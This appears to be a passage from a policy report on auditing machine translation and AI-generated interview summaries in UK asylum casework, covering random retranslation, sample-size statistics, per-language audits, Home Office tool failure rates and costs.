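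Even if a record survives, outsiders may not be able to see it. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, received a request for information about its pilot tests of AI tools in asylum cases. The ICO, the regulator for information rights, decided in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) that the ministry could withhold the information because it concerned policy still being developed and included material provided in confidence. Applicants have a stronger claim to see their own statements than outsiders have to see a ministry's test results, but they can ask only for records they know about.

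Keeping recordings is also risky, because an asylum applicant's account of abuse or political activity could cause serious harm if it leaked to the people they fled. An office could reduce this risk by restricting access and deleting the recording once the time for appeals and audits has passed.

### Appeals and excluded evidence

People who appeal have the strongest reason to look for translation errors, but they must first suspect the translation and find a linguist before the deadline. Appeals also reveal only the errors that hurt applicants. If a mistranslation removes a real contradiction from an applicant's story and the claim succeeds, the applicant has no reason to appeal.

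A missing original can help or harm the affected person, depending on who has to prove the case. In the Kansas search case, it counted against the prosecution, but asylum applicants generally have to establish their own claims. KS, a Turkish applicant, lost his appeal even though the British judge could not find out whether a person or a program had translated his statement.

Tribunals could adapt part of the Kansas approach. If an authority chose the software and didn't keep the original, a judge could refuse to count a discrepancy in the translation against the applicant. This would give authorities a good reason to keep originals. The same rule would be too generous where the applicant's own side used the software, as in *AA v SOSHD*, because the applicant could discard an original that hurt their case.

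Courts that exclude evidence from an unlawful search give police a similar reason to record conversations and use translated consent forms, but exclusion seldom helps innocent drivers.

### How random retranslation works

In random retranslation, an auditor has linguists redo a random sample of an office's past translations, even if no one has complained or suspects an error.

The auditor first needs a list of everything the office translated in a given period, with the language and tool for each item. A computer then picks the sample, because staff might distort the result by choosing translations they already knew were good or ones that had caused trouble.

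A linguist receives the original, with enough of the surrounding text or recording to understand it, and translates it without seeing the machine version. Otherwise a fluent machine translation could influence the linguist, just as wrong suggestions influenced the radiologists in the mammogram experiment.

For text translated into English, a lawyer or experienced caseworker who knows only English can then compare the two versions and mark every difference that could affect a decision. A linguist checks the original to determine which version is right. For an English letter translated into Pashto, both versions are in Pashto, so only a Pashto speaker can compare them. Alternatively, a linguist who hasn't seen the letter can translate the machine's Pashto back into English, and an official can compare the result with what the office meant to write.

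The auditor counts critical errors using a definition agreed before the audit, because an office that could change the definition afterwards would be tempted to exclude its most embarrassing mistakes. The office should reopen any case in which an error may have affected the decision.

Authorities could also send linguists only the sentences that quality estimation software scores worst. *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems* (2026) explains how to calculate how many errors remain after such a review, assuming that the reviewers correct every error they see. Errors that the software wrongly passes stay in the text. In the false-alarm example from the previous section, a linguist who read the 58 flagged sentences would find 8 errors, while one who read 58 random sentences would find fewer than one on average.

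Flagging is therefore much better for correcting errors, but it can't show what the software misses in an office's real work. An office could have linguists correct the flagged sentences and also check a random sample of the unflagged ones.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose that a share p of translations contain a critical error. The chance that n independent samples contain none is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, an auditor can set this chance at 5%:

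(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explain in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that surgeons can use the same rule when they have not yet seen a particular complication. They give the rule for samples of more than 30.

If an auditor finds no errors in 300 samples, they can say with 95% confidence that the tool's error rate is below about 1% (3/300), though the tool may still make errors. A tool with an error rate of 1% or more would produce 300 clean samples no more than about one time in twenty.

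A good tool can easily fail to produce a clean sample:

| True share of translations with a critical error | Chance that 300 samples contain none |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.01% | 97% |

A tool with an error rate of 0.5% would fail a test that requires 300 perfect translations almost four times in five. Publishing the number of errors and the range of error rates compatible with it is therefore better than announcing a pass or fail. One error in 300 translations puts the upper limit of that range at about 1.6%. To show a rate below 1% with one error in the sample, an auditor needs about 475 translations.

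An office also has to decide whether to sample sentences or whole interviews. Finding no critical errors in 3,000 sentences shows that the error rate is below 0.1% per sentence, but even at that rate about a quarter of 300-sentence interviews would contain an error. Finding none in 300 whole interviews shows that fewer than about 1% of interviews contain a critical error. Judges would find the per-interview figure more useful, but it requires far more translation.

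The samples must also be independent, so 30 sentences from each of ten interviews are not equivalent to 300 separate samples. If a bad microphone made some interviews very inaccurate but not others, ten clean interviews would still be compatible with about 26% of all interviews being bad. It would be better to take one sentence, with its context, from each of 300 interviews.

Linguists make mistakes too. If they find only 80% of the critical errors, 300 samples count as about 240, and the limit rises from 1% to 1.25%. They also differ in how they judge quality. *A Bayesian approach to translators' reliability assessment* (2022) estimated a translation's real quality separately from the effects of the text's difficulty and the people involved, but the estimates were too uncertain to distinguish between texts. Linguists probably agree more often about a missing "not" than about overall quality.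 A second linguist should still independently judge each suspected error and some of the translations that the first one passed.

### Why rare languages need their own samples

An audit sample that covers all languages can miss serious problems in one that is seldom translated. Suppose that 2% of an office's translations are from Tigrinya and that one in ten of these contains a critical error, while the software makes no such errors in other languages. The overall critical error rate is only 0.2%, and a random sample of 300 translations has about a 55% chance of containing no critical errors.

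Those 300 samples would include only about six from Tigrinya. Even if all six were translated correctly, the error rate for Tigrinya could still be as high as 39%. To show that the rate is below 1%, an auditor needs 300 Tigrinya samples without errors, the same number as for Spanish.

For *MAPS* (2025), a test of AI agents in several languages, researchers sampled each language separately and manually checked about 2,000 translated items, a quarter of the total. They judged that 94.4% were still answerable, with a margin of error of at most 2.2 percentage points for the whole sample. By the same formula, 0.98/√n, where n is the number of items checked, the margin for a language with 100 checked items would be almost 10 points.

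Sampling each language separately can require many translations. The Home Office said in a written answer about interpreting and translation for asylum claimants that its language unit covered 191 languages, including dialects. Checking 300 translations from each would mean 57,300 checks. An office that translates only 40 statements a year from a language could check them all. It would then know how many of that year's translations had errors, within the limits of the linguist's own accuracy, but a new version of the software might do better or worse the following year.

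### The Home Office's interview summaries

The Home Office has checked a sample of the AI-generated summaries that its Asylum Case Summarisation tool produced in real asylum cases. The tool summarises transcripts of asylum interviews but does not translate them. Errors are easier to find than in a translation because caseworkers can compare a summary with the English transcript. But people who read only the summary have a similar difficulty to people who read only a translation, because they cannot tell from the text what has been left out or changed.

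The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week pilots in 2024. Technical specialists checked every AI summary before caseworkers used it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Caseworkers with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average. Reviewers found decisions of similar quality with and without the tool, but caseworkers never saw the removed summaries, so the pilot could not show what effect they would have had.

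All caseworkers got the tool in April 2026. In its October report, Open Rights Group said that Home Office experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* adds, from the full report, that the experts checked 203 summaries, of which 22% failed a first assessment. They examined 56 at a second stage, and 30 of these failed.

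*The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) cites freedom of information replies that give the first-stage results as 139 passes and 45 failures. That leaves 19 summaries unexplained, though some were probably among those flagged for a second review.

The 45 first-stage failures are 22% of the sample, and the 30 second-stage failures are about 15%. If the experts chose the summaries at random, the 95% confidence intervals for the two rates are roughly 17–28% and 11–20%. A random sample of 203 measures a failure rate about as well for 70,000 summaries as for 7,000, so checking 0.3% may be enough to estimate the rate. But it does very little to protect individual claimants, because nearly all the summaries went unchecked.

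The 0.3% figure is uncertain because it comes from dividing the 203 checks by an estimated 70,000 cases. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced.

According to Illingworth, a summary fails if reviewers judge it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or score it 2 or below for consistency. Reviewers also score relevance, which includes whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score cannot make it fail. The failure rate could therefore exclude summaries with serious omissions and include ones that were accurate but unhelpful. The pilot's 9% included summaries with missing information, so comparing it directly with the later 22% is unreliable.

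The Home Office also has an inbox where caseworkers can report bad summaries, and it received seven reports in the same four months. Even if the tool produced only 7,000 summaries and 15% were unfit for use, caseworkers would have reported fewer than 1% of the roughly 1,000 bad ones. The experts were looking for problems and found dozens in a small sample, while caseworkers had to notice a problem and spend time reporting it, with little to gain.

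The government's main answer is that people still make the decisions. In *Asylum* (2026), the Home Office's reply to a parliamentary question, the minister Alex Norris said that caseworkers cannot use the tool to decide a claim and must read all the evidence. He added that regular quality checks cover whether they have considered every document submitted in support of a claim. If caseworkers always follow these rules, they have a good chance of noticing a bad summary.

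Illingworth replies that the 23 minutes came from reading the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. This may be overstated, because someone who already knows the outline of a case can read about it faster, and pilot users said the summaries worked as a refresher. But faster reading could also be less careful, and the pilot didn't measure what caseworkers missed. The summaries also had no references to the transcript, so suspicious details were harder to check.

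Norris said in another Home Office answer that the ministry does not release details of its processes or tools to claimants, and that this had not changed with the introduction of AI. His successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that claimants are "not specifically told" about it. Claimants know their stories best and have the most to gain from correcting a summary, but they don't know one exists. Illingworth contrasts this with the interview record, which claimants may correct.

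In the first of his two answers, Norris also said that experts were still testing a companion tool that searches information about claimants' countries. Electronic Immigration Network reports that by August Turley had confirmed that this testing had stopped. The ministry plans no independent audit of either tool and, according to Illingworth, explained that they are "still in early deployment and iteration".

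Lawyers could challenge the whole system without finding an error in a particular case. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) lists several failings, including the lack of an adequate assessment of how the tools affect the quality of decisions. The Electronic Immigration Network's summary of the opinion adds that caseworkers are not required to check the AI's output against the source. According to the opinion, fairness requires the Home Office to tell claimants about the AI and show them what it produced.

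This is a legal argument commissioned by a campaign group that wants the tools suspended, not a court ruling. Such a challenge would also need internal documents, and the Home Office has released only redacted versions of its data protection assessments.

### Existing checks on translations

British authorities have examined asylum translations before, but not by regularly retranslating random samples. *An inspection of the Home Office's use of language services*, by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration (ICIBI), covered the quality and accuracy of interpreting and written translations, and how the Home Office checked them. The inspection took place in 2019 and led to three recommendations. In its *Formal Response HO use of Language Services in the asylum process*, the Home Office said that a working group had collected data on interpreters and mapped the need for them.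 An inspection like this can reveal weak management, but years may pass before the next one.

The court interpreting tests described earlier are more regular. Assessors attend even when nobody has complained, so authorities already accept that language work should be checked when nobody suspects an error. Extending these checks to machine translation would mainly require someone to keep the originals.

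The Home Office also reviews samples of its asylum decisions. Asylum Information Database's *Regular procedure* reports that only 52% of decisions met the ministry's standards in 2024. It also cites the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, which found "significant or fail errors" in 42% of the decisions sampled in the year to May 2025. The Electronic Immigration Network describes another exercise, in which a casework team sampled 47 of 348 cases.

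A reviewer who reads only the English file could approve a decision that rests entirely on a mistranslation. The ministry's staff already select and review cases, and the ministry could add a linguist to some of those reviews. The linguist would retranslate one important passage from the original, and the reviewer would consider whether any difference could have affected the decision.

The UN's refugee agency, UNHCR, published an audit of Home Office asylum interviews in March 2026. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, the Home Office fully accepted seven of the audit's ten recommendations and partly accepted the other three, which covered interpreter training, performance measurement and having a second person review more cases. The last of these is the closest to what random retranslation would require.

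### Costs and objections

Auditing individual sentences is fairly cheap. If, for example, a sentence has 15 words and a linguist charges 15 pence a word, retranslating 300 sentences would cost £675 per language, or £1,350 with two linguists, plus the cost of managing the audit and reading the context. For 20 languages, the two linguists would cost £27,000. Retranslating 300 whole interviews of 300 sentences each would cost about £200,000 per language, even with only one linguist.

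An office may need fewer expert ratings to choose between two tools than to measure a tool's error rate. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) notes that professional translators cost more than untrained raters and calculates how few expert ratings are needed to rank translation systems reliably. But even the best of several tools may be too inaccurate for witness statements, which only an error rate can show.

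For some languages, a shortage of linguists limits audits more than money does. A Tigrinya linguist who spends an hour on an audit has one hour less for interpreting. This is a good reason to audit important texts first, such as witness statements and consent forms, and leave out messages about taxi times.

Retranslating a random sample avoids most of the delay of checking every translation before use. But the check happens after the translation has been used, when the authorities might already have deported the person concerned. An office could instead draw its sample before deciding claims and delay only the claims in the sample. Sampling would still miss most mistranslations. If an office makes 50,000 translations a year and checks 300, each mistranslation has only a 0.6% chance of being checked.

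The results can still help people outside the sample if the office publishes them by language and tool. A lawyer who learns that a tool makes critical errors in 4% of Pashto statements has a reason to request the original and pay for a new translation, even if the client has not noticed an error.

Strict rules may also lead staff to use machine translation secretly on their own phones, where auditors will never see it. Suppose an office makes 10,000 translations a year, of which 6,000 are recorded and 4,000 are made secretly. If 1% of the recorded translations and 5% of the secret ones contain critical errors, an audit would find an error rate of about 1%, although the true rate is 2.6%.

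The best way to limit secret use of unapproved apps is probably to provide an approved one that is as easy to use as a personal phone and saves the original automatically. Staff should also be able to record using an unapproved app in an emergency without getting into trouble. A nurse could then add the conversation to the file, where a linguist could find it.
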